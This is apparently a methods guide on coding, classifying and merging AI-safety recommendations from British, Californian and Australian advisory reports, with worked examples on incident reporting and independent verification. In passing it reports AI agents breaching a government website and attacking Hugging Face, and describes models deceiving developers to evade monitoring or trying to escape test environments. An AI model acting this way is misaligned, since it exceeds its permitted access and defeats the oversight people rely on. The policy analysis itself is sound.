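Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that departs from what an AI system's developers or users intended. The last field is empty because the government released the recommendations without the review's findings.

The addressee and the actor are easy to confuse. If a coder entered "government" in both fields, a duty on developers to report incidents would look the same as a duty on public agencies to report them.

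The strength field can be "must", "should" or "consider". "The Committee recommends that" counts as "should". The field records only the strength of the advice to the addressee, and any legal force on companies goes in the action field. In recommendation 3, the officials told the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so the strength is "consider" even though the reporting would be binding.

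On the day he released the text, the Prime Minister blurred the distinction between the officials' recommendations and the government's response. He told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", as quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, but his government had promised mandatory reporting that day as part of its response. A coder who relied on his description would record stronger advice than the officials gave.

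When a body asks someone to consider a specific measure, the coder enters the measure under action and "consider" under strength. Counts of support should report these records separately from firmer ones. Recommendation 8, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, produces two such records because the officials asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation "and/or" the separate "failure to prevent" offence. The coder should link the two records as possible alternatives.

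Other recommendations state only a goal. The Australian parliamentary committee asked the government to consider ways of sharing the economic gains from AI companies and data centres. The Australian Academy of Science objected in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* that the committee had not proposed a concrete solution. The action field for this record can therefore contain only "find ways to share the gains", and should not include the 2.5 per cent levy that the academy proposes.

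Sometimes a recommendation to consider something includes a task that can be checked. Under another of the Rapid Review's recommendations, described in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agencies responsible for national crisis plans should consider how AI could affect the hazards in those plans, then report their findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026. Reporting is a definite action with a deadline, so the recommendation's strength is "should".

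### A worked example from the Australian final report

The Australian committee asks several things of frontier laboratories in the first five recommendations of its final report. Piper Alderman condenses these requests into "active risk monitoring, clear incident reporting deadlines and independent evaluation and auditing". Coding this summary gives four records.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
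|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | "active risk monitoring" | "clear incident reporting deadlines" | "independent evaluation" | "auditing" |
| Addressee | Australian Government | Australian Government | Australian Government | Australian Government |
| Actor | Frontier laboratories | Frontier laboratories | Frontier laboratories | Frontier laboratories |
| Action | Monitor | Report by a deadline | Allow independent evaluation | Undergo independent audits |
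| Object | Risks of unspecified kinds | Incidents of unspecified kinds | AI models | Empty |
| Triggering condition | Empty | An incident | Empty | Empty |
| Threshold or deadline | Empty | A deadline of unspecified length | Empty | Empty |
| Strength | Should | Should | Should | Should |
| Jurisdiction | Australia | Australia | Australia | Australia |
| Stated reason | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
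| Location | Recommendations 1–5 | Recommendations 1–5 | Recommendations 1–5; p. xx | Recommendations 1–5 |

The reporting requirement and its deadline stay in one record because the deadline has no meaning without the report. Evaluation and auditing get separate records because a laboratory could let outsiders test a model and still refuse an audit of its procedures. This split is debatable, and if the committee uses both words for a single process, records 3 and 4 should be merged.

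Page xx has some detail on record 3. The committee envisages evaluators working inside a laboratory with "employee-like access" to its systems and activities. It also suggests that laboratories training models offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. The coder adds both points as notes and marks them as coming from the discussion.

According to Xinhua, the committee argued in its October letter that the June breach showed the need for robust safeguards. That reason belongs in the letter's own records, not in the empty reason field for the final report. If it were copied there, readers couldn't tell whether the committee gave the same reason in the final report, a different one or none.

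An empty field in a record made from a summary may mean only that the summariser left something out. Coders should therefore enter "not stated" when they have read the full passage and found nothing, and "not checked" when they have not read it. The empty cells in the table are all "not checked" until someone compares them with the committee's own text, except the actor for Recommendation 25, on licences for AI infrastructure such as large data centres. That cell is "not stated" because Piper Alderman notes that the committee leaves open who would need a licence and who would issue it.

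When the coder replaces the summary with the committee's wording, each record needs both the opening phrase and its own item. In paragraph 2.92 of the workplace report, "The Committee recommends that the Australian Government" appears once, above all three items, so an item copied without it doesn't show who the recommendation is addressed to. The location should include the paragraph number, if there is one, and the printed page number, which usually differs from the PDF page number.

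## Classifying recommendations with shared taxonomies

The fields in a recommendation record hold each report's own words. One record might contain "independent evaluation", another "verification of safety claims" and a third "auditing", so a search for any one phrase would miss the other two. A taxonomy is a defined set of categories for sorting records, and it gives the coder a standard term to enter beside the original wording.

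### Why separate fields work better than a tree

A taxonomy is mainly useful here for grouping records that might match. A collection of 200 records has 19,900 possible pairs, which is a lot for a person to compare. If the coder sorts the records into 20 equal categories, only 900 pairs fall within a category. But someone who compares records only within categories will miss any duplicate that the coder put in the wrong one.

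In a tree, each record has one place, so the designer has to decide which distinction comes first. California's panel recommended that developers show they can shut down their models in an emergency and that state officials be able to order a shutdown. A tree that divides records by actor first would put these proposals on different branches, while one that divides them only by action would keep them together but prevent readers from picking out the proposals that give the state a new power. If actor and action are separate fields, the coder enters "shutdown" as the action for both records and "developer" or "state" as the actor, and readers can filter by either field.

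Four fields are enough for most purposes: the risk, the action, the actor, and the stage of an AI system's life at which the action applies. Separate fields also need far fewer categories than a single tree. For example, eight risks, ten actions, five actors and four stages make 27 codes, but a tree that kept the same distinctions would need 1,600 categories at its lowest level.

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), a team led from MIT, tried to unify existing classifications of AI risk and found a single scheme too limited. Some classifications listed broad causes, such as humans creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others listed specific hazards, such as noisy training data, and the two kinds did not map onto each other. The team built two taxonomies, one for causes and one for hazards, which readers can use separately or together.

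However, each separate field gives the coder another decision to make, and sources often do not contain the answer. In the causal taxonomy, 31% of the risks are coded "other" for intent, which the team used when a source did not make clear whether the cause was intentional, and 25% have no clear timing. Coders need the "not stated" value here too so that they do not guess.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

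Few synthesists need to invent a taxonomy from nothing. Best-fit framework synthesis is a method for adapting an existing one:

1. Choose the existing scheme that comes closest to covering the material.
2. Code every record against it and set aside whatever does not fit.
3. Group the leftover records by what they have in common, then add categories, widen definitions or change the structure to hold them.
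4. Recode the records with the revised scheme, and repeat until few are left over.

The method comes from health research. In 2011, Carroll, Booth and Cooper published a worked example, a review of people's views on taking substances that might prevent cancer. Slattery and colleagues used the method for AI risks. They searched for published classifications, chose the one that best suited their purpose, and revised it until it fit the risks in their database. They began with 43 documents and had added 22 more by March 2025, repeating the process as they did so. The database now contains 1,612 risks.

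Starting from an existing taxonomy saves time and keeps the results comparable with other work that uses it. However, coders may force recommendations into its categories, so those that only partly fit are never set aside as unclassified. Coders should be able to assign a recommendation to a category and also mark it as a poor fit, so that the next revision of the taxonomy can consider these recommendations along with the unclassified ones.

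### The MIT taxonomy of mitigations

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, applies a similar method to measures that reduce AI risk, which it calls mitigations. The team chose 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including government reports, standards guidance, academic research and proposed legislation. They extracted 831 mitigations and gave each an identifier, a name and, where possible, a description. People did the final extraction and classification after language models gave mixed results.

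The team did not choose one existing framework as its starting point. It extracted the mitigations from four of the documents and grouped them by theme, trying five ways of dividing them:

- by stage of risk management, such as identifying or assessing a risk;
- by stage of the AI system's life, from design to use;
- by who designs, carries out or enforces the measure;
- by the risk it addresses;
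- by whether it changes the model or changes what people do.

The team used elements of the second and fifth structures as the initial taxonomy because together they covered the largest share of mitigations. It then classified everything it had extracted, reviewed what did not fit, gathered comments from its members, revised the taxonomy and tested it on a new document. It went through this cycle three times and ended with four categories and 23 subcategories.

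| Category | Items | Share of 831 | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35), safety decision frameworks (31) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), post-deployment monitoring (50) |
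| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37), incident reporting (30) |
| Not classified | 16 | 2% | None |

The six subcategories of transparency and accountability add up to 173, two more than the published total for the category. The error is too small to affect any conclusion.

The final taxonomy held 815 of the 831 items, or 98%. This share is high partly because the team had revised the categories until they fitted these documents, and partly because some categories are broad. Two subcategories, "risk management" and "testing and auditing", hold 30% of all the items. The 16 leftovers came from eight documents. Some are about strategy and communications, such as "avoiding hype" and giving testimony to policymakers. Others, such as "safety culture", describe a condition of an organisation that is hard to turn into a specific action.

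The item counts are a poor guide to how much support a measure has. The Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies 203 of the 831 items, and a 2023 British government paper on frontier AI safety supplies 170. Together they account for 45% of the total, while California's Senate Bill 1047 supplies 10 items. A topic that NIST covered in detail will therefore look popular even if few other documents mentioned it.

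Saeri and colleagues call the 831 mitigations "distinct" only in the sense that each has its own entry. They did not merge the same measure across documents, so five documents proposing third-party audits would produce at least five entries. The number of documents that mention a subcategory is therefore a better guide than the number of entries to how widely authors share an idea. Data governance has nearly twice as many entries as incident reporting (57 against 30) but appears in fewer documents (7 against 11). Whistleblower protection has only 10 entries but appears in as many documents as data governance.

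Documents can also use the same label for different actions. All 13 documents discuss risk management, but some definitions include an organisation's rules and culture while others emphasise monitoring a system after release. In an earlier survey of AI experts, which the MIT team cites, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about "enterprise risk management", the highest share for any practice. "Red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave, covers many methods and kinds of threat, and there is little agreement on who should do it. A coder should therefore classify each passage by the action it recommends.

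### Comparing the available taxonomies

*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes an archive from Georgetown and Purdue universities of laws, regulations and standards that deal directly with AI. The archive had several hundred documents at its launch in July 2024. Annotators decide which of 77 codes apply to each document. The codes fall into five domains: risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and the sectors where people use the AI. Risk factors are properties of a system, such as bias or poor security, and harms are the possible consequences, such as injury or financial loss.

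The AGORA team borrowed its risk codes from NIST and its harm codes from earlier work on AI incidents, but developed its governance strategy codes over the first months of annotation. Someone merging recommendations could likewise borrow a different scheme for each field.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Structure | Best use for advisory reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT mitigation taxonomy | Measures that reduce AI risk | 4 categories, 23 subcategories | Actions by companies |
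| MIT risk taxonomy | Risks from AI | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | Risks |
| AGORA | Laws, regulations and standards | 5 domains, 77 codes | Actions by governments; incentives |
| AIR 2024 | Risks named in government and company policies | 4 levels, 314 categories at the finest | Detail on particular kinds of misuse |

AIR 2024, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, is too detailed for most of this work. With a few hundred recommendations, most of its 314 categories would be empty and many others would contain only one. The detail would help someone comparing, for example, exactly which uses of AI different bodies want to ban.

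The MIT risk taxonomy suits the risk field better, but it needs two adjustments. The first concerns its governance failure subdomain, which covers regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI. Almost every recommendation in an advisory report responds to a gap in regulation, so coders who used this subdomain freely would put most of the collection into it. They should use it only for records whose source gives no more specific risk.

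The taxonomy also sorts risks by kind and has no scale for severity, so severity needs a separate field. California's report covers only catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters. State law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. A criminal's cyberattack and a model pursuing its own goals could both meet that definition, though they belong in different subdomains.

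The stage field needs more than the causal taxonomy's two values, before and after deployment. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on "internal deployment, training, and enforceable containment" as one of its ten gaps. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before its public release, and coders could reasonably put it under either value. A workable set of four values would be training, internal testing and use, public release, and use after release.

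Some categories combine two fields, such as action and stage, in one label. The MIT mitigation taxonomy, for example, has a subcategory for post-deployment monitoring but none for monitoring during training. A coder could put the Australian committee's call for "active risk monitoring" in that subcategory or under risk management, but either choice would add something the phrase does not contain. The coder can avoid this choice by recording only "monitor" in the action field and "not stated" in the stage field.

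### Whether company measures can hold advice to governments

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their documents mainly cover organisations that develop or deploy frontier AI, with less coverage of regulators, buyers, users and affected communities. Advisory reports often recommend actions that governments would take themselves, so they are a hard test of the taxonomy.

The 11 Californian proposals in CalMatters' summary make a small trial. Seven have a natural subcategory:

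- independent testing of models goes under testing and auditing;
- the state's shutdown power and the developers' shutdown demonstrations both go under incident response and recovery;
- wider whistleblower protection and faster incident reporting each have a subcategory of their own;
- limits on using AI to design AI fit safety decision frameworks;
- disclosure of the computing resources that companies use to automate AI development fits system documentation.

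The other four do not fit because they require the state to act and affect developers only indirectly or later. California would license the organisations that check AI models, consider assigning evaluations to them, fund a public computing service called CalCompute, and set state standards for safety, security and transparency. The seven proposals that fit are 64% of the 11, well below the 98% that the MIT team achieved on its own documents. Another coder might place one or two proposals differently, but licences for auditors would still have no obvious place in the scheme.

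Best-fit synthesis adds categories for recommendations that don't fit the existing ones. The unplaced Californian recommendations suggest adding regulation of verifiers, public standards, and public funding. The coder then tries the expanded scheme on the British proposals that SCL summarises. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, which fits if the coder widens "public standards" to include limits on risk. It also wants a new regulator, clearer liability and criminal offences, and published objectives for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. These need three more categories, for public institutions, liability and penalties, and international cooperation.

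The Australian final report adds less. Piper Alderman describes proposals for a standing parliamentary committee, which fits under public institutions, and more money for the Australian AI Safety Institute, which fits under public funding. Early access for Australian agencies fits the existing MIT scheme, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* gives government access as an example of third-party system access. Only the limited-use protections don't fit well anywhere, because they concern incident reporting but bind the regulator rather than the reporting company.

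The first two passes each produced three new categories, and the third produced one. Three passes over press and law-firm summaries cannot show that the scheme is complete, but the drop is encouraging. Some of the new categories could have come from AGORA, since its governance strategies already include creating institutions and its incentives include fines and subsidies. Using AGORA's codes for these would make it easier to compare the recommendations with existing law.

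The MIT taxonomy therefore works for duties that a government would place on companies, but it needs extra categories for actions the government would take itself. Even when a proposal fits, its category may not show who would act. The state's power to order a shutdown and a developer's shutdown procedure both fall under "incident response and recovery", so the actor field has to stay separate.

### A worked example on independent verification

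The British, Californian and Australian reports all call for outsiders to check frontier AI developers. The British committee's proposed regulator could require independent verification of developers' safety claims. SCL adds that developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A system would need a new assessment if its capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. The committee lists access to models and verification of claims as separate gaps.

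California's proposals focus more on the verifiers themselves. Companies would undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical expertise. In its October letter, the Australian committee proposed that the evaluators it wants inside laboratories also report risks and incidents to the government, according to UA.News.

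| Proposal | MIT mitigation taxonomy | An AGORA code that applies |
|---|---|---|
| UK: verification of safety claims | Testing and auditing | Evaluation |
| UK: access for evaluators | Third-party system access | Evaluation |
| California: testing at every stage | Testing and auditing | Evaluation |
| California: licences for verifiers | None | Access to business opportunities |
| Australia: independent evaluation and auditing | Testing and auditing | Evaluation |
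| Australia: evaluators inside laboratories | Third-party system access | Evaluation |

Like the British committee, the MIT scheme separates checking a model from getting access to it. But its testing and auditing category covers both internal and external evaluation, with examples ranging from third-party audits to bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. A company's tests of its own model would get the same label as the committee's proposal, even though the committee made that proposal because companies currently judge their own systems.

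AGORA's code for access to business opportunities covers California's licences, because it includes the right to do business at all. Its evaluation code loses more detail. It covers both "requiring" and "encouraging" evaluation, so the code alone does not show whether a company could refuse. The code's sample text instructs the US Secretary of Defense to set performance objectives and metrics, which has little in common with an outside evaluator working in a private laboratory.

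Neither classification shows who chooses or pays the verifier, which matters because a verifier may depend on the company it is checking. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 worth of model access used in the investigation for free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. California's proposal that the state consider assigning evaluations is meant to reduce that dependence, but it is a leftover under the MIT scheme.

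A few extra fields for verification records make these differences visible.

| Field | UK | California | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier checks | Developers' safety claims | Models | Models, and a laboratory's systems and activities |
| Access | "Meaningful" | Not checked | Like an employee's |
| Who approves the verifier | Not checked | The state, by licence | Not checked |
| Who chooses the verifier | Not checked | Possibly the state | Not checked |
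| Who pays | Not checked | Companies pay fees to auditors | Not checked |
| Who receives the results | Not checked | Not checked | The government, under the October letter |
| When checks happen | After material changes, among other times | At every stage | Not checked |

The first row separates two proposals that look alike under both taxonomies. A British verifier would check a developer's claims about its system, so a developer that made few claims might give the verifier little to check, unless the law also specified which claims it had to make. An Australian evaluator working inside the laboratory could find problems that the developer had never mentioned. California considered both kinds of check. In his September order, Newsom asked the panel about placing verifiers in laboratories and, separately, about verifying the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies already have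 to file, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The coder also has to compare the Californian proposals with existing law before recording them as new. Senate Bill 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, already requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, as The Next Web reported while the bill was awaiting his signature. The panel's licences may extend that scheme or largely repeat it. Compulsory testing is easier to classify, because a state can certify verifiers without requiring any company to use them.

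## Deciding whether two recommendations are the same

Categories group similar recommendations, but two recommendations in one category may still involve different actions. For example, the MIT mitigation taxonomy's single subcategory for incident reporting could include a 48-hour reporting deadline, a duty to report near misses, and legal protection for companies that report voluntarily. A government could adopt any one of these without the other two, so merging them would misrepresent what the advisory bodies recommended.

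### The two-way test

To compare two records, A and B, the coder asks whether the government would also have carried out B if it carried out A in full, and vice versa. The records are duplicates only if both answers are yes.

The reports advise different governments, so a British recommendation could not match an Australian one as written. The coder therefore first replaces names with roles. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services becomes "the public body that receives reports". The coder then imagines one government receiving both recommendations.

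If either answer is no, the coder also needs to record how the two recommendations differ. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes a scheme for this, intended for organisations that have to follow several cybersecurity or privacy standards at once. One of its methods uses five relations from set theory.

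| Relation of A to B | Does A carry out B? | Does B carry out A? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Yes | Yes | A: early access for agencies to models trained in Australia (October letter). B: the same request in the final report |
| Subset | No | Yes | A: report critical incidents within 15 days. B: report them within 48 hours |
| Superset | Yes | No | A: independent testing during training, development and deployment. B: independent testing during training only |
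| Intersecting | No | No, but they share content | A: a British regulator may suspend services with uncontrollable risks. B: California may order a shutdown in an emergency |
| None | No | No | A: mandatory incident reporting. B: public funding for CalCompute |

The two Australian recommendations are the same only if they cover the same agencies. According to UA.News, the letter proposed access for the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. Piper Alderman's summary of the final report mentions only "Australian agencies". If those also include the Australian AI Safety Institute, the letter's recommendation is a subset of the final report's.

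The answer to both questions is no for "intersecting" and for "none". To tell them apart, the coder also has to ask whether one action could carry out part of both recommendations. Shutting down a dangerous public service in an emergency would use both the British and the Californian powers, so those two intersect.

Coders can easily reverse "subset" and "superset". For example, a 48-hour rule requires more than a 15-day rule, but fewer reporting systems comply with it. Let S(A) be the set of situations in which someone has fully carried out A. Carrying out A also carries out B exactly when S(A) ⊆ S(B), so the more demanding recommendation has the smaller set. The table compares what the recommendations require, and the codebook should state that it does too. It may be simpler to write "A contains B" whenever carrying out A would also carry out B.

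Some recommendations are related without sharing any content. More money for the Australian AI Safety Institute would probably help it evaluate models, but a government can provide the money without requiring evaluations, or require evaluations without providing the money. NIST IR 8477 has a separate method for cases where one item supports another. In a collection of recommendations, a note linking the two records is usually enough.

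### Wording, meaning and function

NIST IR 8477 also asks anyone mapping two items to state the basis for the match. A *syntactic* match is based on the items' wording, a *semantic* match on their meaning, and a *functional* match on the results of carrying out each one.

The three can give different answers for the same pair. California's "kill switch" and the British power to "suspend services" have no words in common, but in some emergencies they would have the same effect. In Australia, the October letter asked for developers to report incidents and also, as Xinhua reported, for independent experts inside AI companies to report them. These two requests have similar wording but could have different effects, because the experts could report something that the company had missed or wanted to keep quiet.

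The best-known demonstration of how misleading shared words can be comes from AI ethics. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents from companies, governments and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, but judging by the counts, organisations around the world seemed to be converging on these five.

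Jobin and colleagues found much less agreement on what each principle meant, why it mattered, which issues and actors it applied to, and how to put it into practice. Under transparency, some documents called for systems whose decisions people can understand, while others called for organisations to disclose how they use data. Documents that discussed responsibility assigned it variously to developers, designers, institutions or whole industries. So although 73 of the 84 guidelines (87%) included transparency, they did not all make the same request.

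This problem should affect advisory reports less, because recommendations are usually more specific than principles. It remains for short labels such as "independent evaluation" and "incident reporting". Similar wording helps find pairs that might match, whether a person searches for them or a language model scores their similarity, but the decision to merge should depend on the recommendations' function.

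### Incident reporting, field by field

The UK, Californian and Australian reports all recommend incident reporting. A summary that said only this would be accurate, but comparing the fields shows how much of each proposal it would leave out. The table also includes Australia's Rapid Review because its officials made a separate recommendation on the subject.

| Field | UK committee | California panel | Australian committee | Rapid Review, recommendation 3 |
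|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Not checked; presumably developers | Frontier developers | Frontier laboratories | Not stated; presumably AI companies |
| To whom | Not checked | Government agencies | The government, under the October letter | Not stated |
| What counts | Incidents | Critical safety incidents, with wider reporting of other incidents | Incidents of unspecified kinds | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, among others |
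| Near misses | Yes, according to SCL | Not checked | Not checked | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | Not checked | 48 hours for critical incidents | "Clear", of unspecified length | "Time-bound", of unspecified length |
| Strength | Should | Should | Should | Consider |

The Australian letter was more specific about who should report than the summary of the final report. According to UA.News, it covered developers of frontier models who deploy models or autonomous agents in Australia. The system that entered the Medicare portal was an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, as EconoTimes reported, and OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI sells other products in Australia, so the proposal would probably have applied to the company. The proposal might not apply to a laboratory with no Australian customers, even if one of its test agents broke into an Australian website.

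**To whom.** Under SB 53, as enacted in 2025, developers' reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. CalMatters writes that the panel would "expand reporting of AI safety incidents to government agencies", which could mean more kinds of incident or more agencies. How the report is sent also matters. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, according to EconoTimes, and Services Australia took until 15 September to inform the national cyber security centre. A duty to tell "the government" would not prevent such a delay unless it specified an office and a channel.

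The field for what counts as an incident shows why it is worth reading the primary text. CalMatters describes the current Californian duty as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and one of them requires no actual harm. Under that one, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A coder who relied on the press summary would make the existing law look narrower than it is, and the panel's proposal look more novel.

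Even so, the Act would probably not have covered the Medicare incident, in which nobody was hurt. Newsom's September order asked for new definitions that include loss of control, "such as the Hugging Face attack", as quoted in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Because the order shows only what the governor asked the panel to consider, loss of control should stay out of the panel's record until someone finds it in the panel's own report.

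**Near misses.** A near miss might be a model that tries to leave its test environment but is contained. The Society for Computers & Law suggests that the British proposal includes near misses, which a coder should check in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's discussion of incident reporting, from page 16. Recommendation 4 of Australia's Rapid Review mentions near misses but does not recommend a duty to report them. Bot Mutiny quotes the officials as asking the government to explore support for timely reports, such as protections for developers and others who disclose incidents. A search for "near misses" would pair recommendation 4 with the British proposal, although the first would encourage reports and the second would require them.

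**Deadline.** California's panel proposed a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, in place of SB 53's 15 days. SB 53 also sets a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so recording 15 days as the only current deadline would be wrong.

Two proposals for a 48-hour reporting deadline also differ if one runs from the incident and the other from its discovery, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't penalize slow detection. SB 53's 15-day limit runs from the developer's discovery of the incident. The Medicare incident took place on 18 June, OpenAI detected it in August, and the notification arrived 84 days after the incident. If OpenAI detected it on 31 August, the company took 10 days to report and would have met a 15-day limit. If OpenAI detected it on 1 August, the company took 40 days and would have missed that limit.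 It would have missed a 48-hour limit in either case.

Coders should leave words such as "promptly" as they are. CNA reported that the Australian government would make companies report "immediately" when their models go rogue, but HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the length of the reporting period is unclear, so a coder who changed "immediately" to 24 hours would be inventing a number.

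### Which proposals match

The coder has to handle empty fields consistently before assigning relations. If a field is "not stated", any choice the government makes would satisfy that part of the recommendation. If a field is "not checked", any relation that depends on it is provisional.

| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California's 48 hours and SB 53's 15 days | 48 hours contains 15 days | Only the deadline differs |
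| Australian letter and final report | Equal, provisionally | Both want incident reports by clear deadlines |
| Australian committee and Rapid Review recommendation 3 | The committee's proposal contains the officials' | A government that introduces a duty has considered it, but the reverse need not hold |
| UK committee and California panel | Intersecting, provisionally | The British proposal covers near misses; the Californian one has a 48-hour limit |
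| UK and Australian committees | Intersecting, provisionally | The British proposal covers near misses; the Australian one requires deadlines |
| California panel and Australian committee | California's contains Australia's, or they intersect | It depends on which incidents the Australian committee meant |
| Australian reports by developers and by resident experts | Intersecting | Both inform the government of incidents, but through different people |

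Only one of the seven pairs is a likely duplicate, and both recommendations in it come from the same committee. Some of the other relations could change once a coder checks the missing fields. For example, if the British committee also recommends clear deadlines, its proposal would contain the Australian one.

A careless reader could mistake a vague recommendation for support for a specific one. Any fixed time limit, including 48 hours or 30 days, would satisfy a call for "clear deadlines", so a recommendation for a specific limit also supports clear deadlines, but the reverse is not true. For example, California's panel supports having a clear deadline, but the Australian committee has not endorsed 48 hours.

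The coder can check these judgements with test incidents, by choosing a few events and asking whether each proposal would require a report, from whom and by when. Three would be enough to start with: the Medicare incident, a failed attempt to leave a test environment, and a model deceiving its developer about what it is doing. If the answers differ for any of these, the proposals are not the same. Matching answers for all three do not prove that the proposals are the same, because they could still differ on a fourth.

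### How to merge

True duplicates can share one entry that keeps every source passage, location and date. If one record contains another, or two records partly overlap, they should remain separate, but they can belong to the same cluster if they share an action that someone could carry out by itself. The cluster then needs a summary statement. The synthesist can check it with one half of the duplicate test, by asking whether carrying out each recommendation in the cluster would also carry out the summary. If any recommendation fails this test, the summary is too strong.

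Suppose someone merging the reports writes, "Developers should report all incidents and near misses to the government within 48 hours." Each part has a source, but no body recommended the combination. The requirement to report near misses comes from Britain, and the 48-hour limit comes from California, where it would apply only to critical incidents. The California panel might have thought 48 hours far too short for reporting every near miss. A weaker version of the merged recommendation would pass the check.

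| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Summary statement | Frontier AI developers should have a legal duty to report at least their most serious safety incidents |
| Members | UK committee; California panel; Australian committee (letter and final report, as one family) |
| Variants on deadline | 48 hours for critical incidents (California); clear but unspecified (Australia); not checked (UK) |
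| Variants on scope | Near misses included (UK, according to SCL); critical incidents plus wider reporting (California); unspecified (Australia) |
| Weaker, related | Rapid Review recommendation 3, which asks the government to "consider" a duty |
| Linked but separate | Reports by experts inside laboratories; protections for companies that report |

The term "legal duty" is justified for Australia because, according to Piper Alderman, the committee wants compliance measures and penalties. The British record still depends on the assumption that developers would do the reporting. The Rapid Review does not belong in the group, because considering a duty would not carry out what the summary recommends. Changing "consider" to "should" is probably the easiest way to make a summary too strong by accident.

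A summary that fits every recommendation in a cluster is often weaker than any one of them. SB 53 already meets the summary above, so a reader who saw only the summary might conclude that California had nothing left to do, even though the panel wanted wider reporting and a much shorter deadline. The summary therefore always has to appear with the list of variants, and a status such as "enacted" should apply to individual recommendations, never to the whole cluster.

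The summary of a cluster should also be specific. "Governments should improve oversight of frontier AI" is too general because it would fit nearly every recommendation in the five reports. The summary should name an actor and an action, as the recommendations in the cluster do. If those recommendations have no specific action in common, they do not belong in one cluster.

### Why matches cannot be chained

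It is tempting to build clusters by adding any record that resembles one already there. Three of the 2026 proposals show what can go wrong:

- **A (California):** Developers report critical safety incidents to the state within 48 hours.
- **B (Australia, October letter):** Independent experts inside AI companies report safety findings and incidents to the government.
- **C (UK):** Developers of high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access.

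Recommendation A resembles B because both would send incident reports to the government, and B resembles C because both would let outsiders examine a developer's work. But A and C have no action in common, and a government could adopt either without the other. Chaining the matches would put all three in one cluster, and the synthesist would have to write a summary about "oversight" to cover them.

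This happens because each match rests on different content. It can also happen within a single field if coders ignore small differences. Suppose they treat two deadlines as the same whenever the longer is no more than double the shorter. Deadlines of 2, 4, 8 and 15 days would form a chain, because 4 is twice 2, 8 is twice 4, and 15 is less than twice 8. Grouping them would make 48 hours equivalent to 15 days, although California's panel proposed replacing one with the other.

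The strict relations, equality and containment, carry over along a chain of records. If A equals B and B equals C under the two-way test, then A equals C. Containment carries over in one direction, so if carrying out A carries out B, and carrying out B carries out C, then carrying out A carries out C. Intersection does not reliably carry over, and neither does a judgement that two records are "close enough".

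Before accepting a cluster, a coder should therefore compare every pair in it. Some clustering algorithms apply a similar rule automatically, while others chain matches by design. A cluster of five records has ten pairs, which is manageable, but one of 20 has 190. For large clusters, the coder can check every record against the summary statement and then compare only the records that differ most, such as those with the shortest and longest deadlines. If two of them share no action, the coder should split the cluster. A record that fits both halves, as B does here, can be listed in each but should count only once in the total.

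## Measuring whether different coders reach the same result

Two careful people can apply the two-way test to the same pair of recommendations and reach different answers. If this happens often, the merged list depends on who did the merging. A synthesist can check for this by having a second coder independently repeat a sample of the work and measuring inter-coder agreement, or how closely their decisions match.

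### Why each step needs its own test

Coders can disagree about where one recommendation ends and the next begins, which category a record belongs in, and whether two records match. Agreement on one of these questions is weak evidence of agreement on the others. For example, two coders might put every recommendation on incident reporting in the same category but disagree about half the matches within it, and an average over all their decisions would hide that disagreement.

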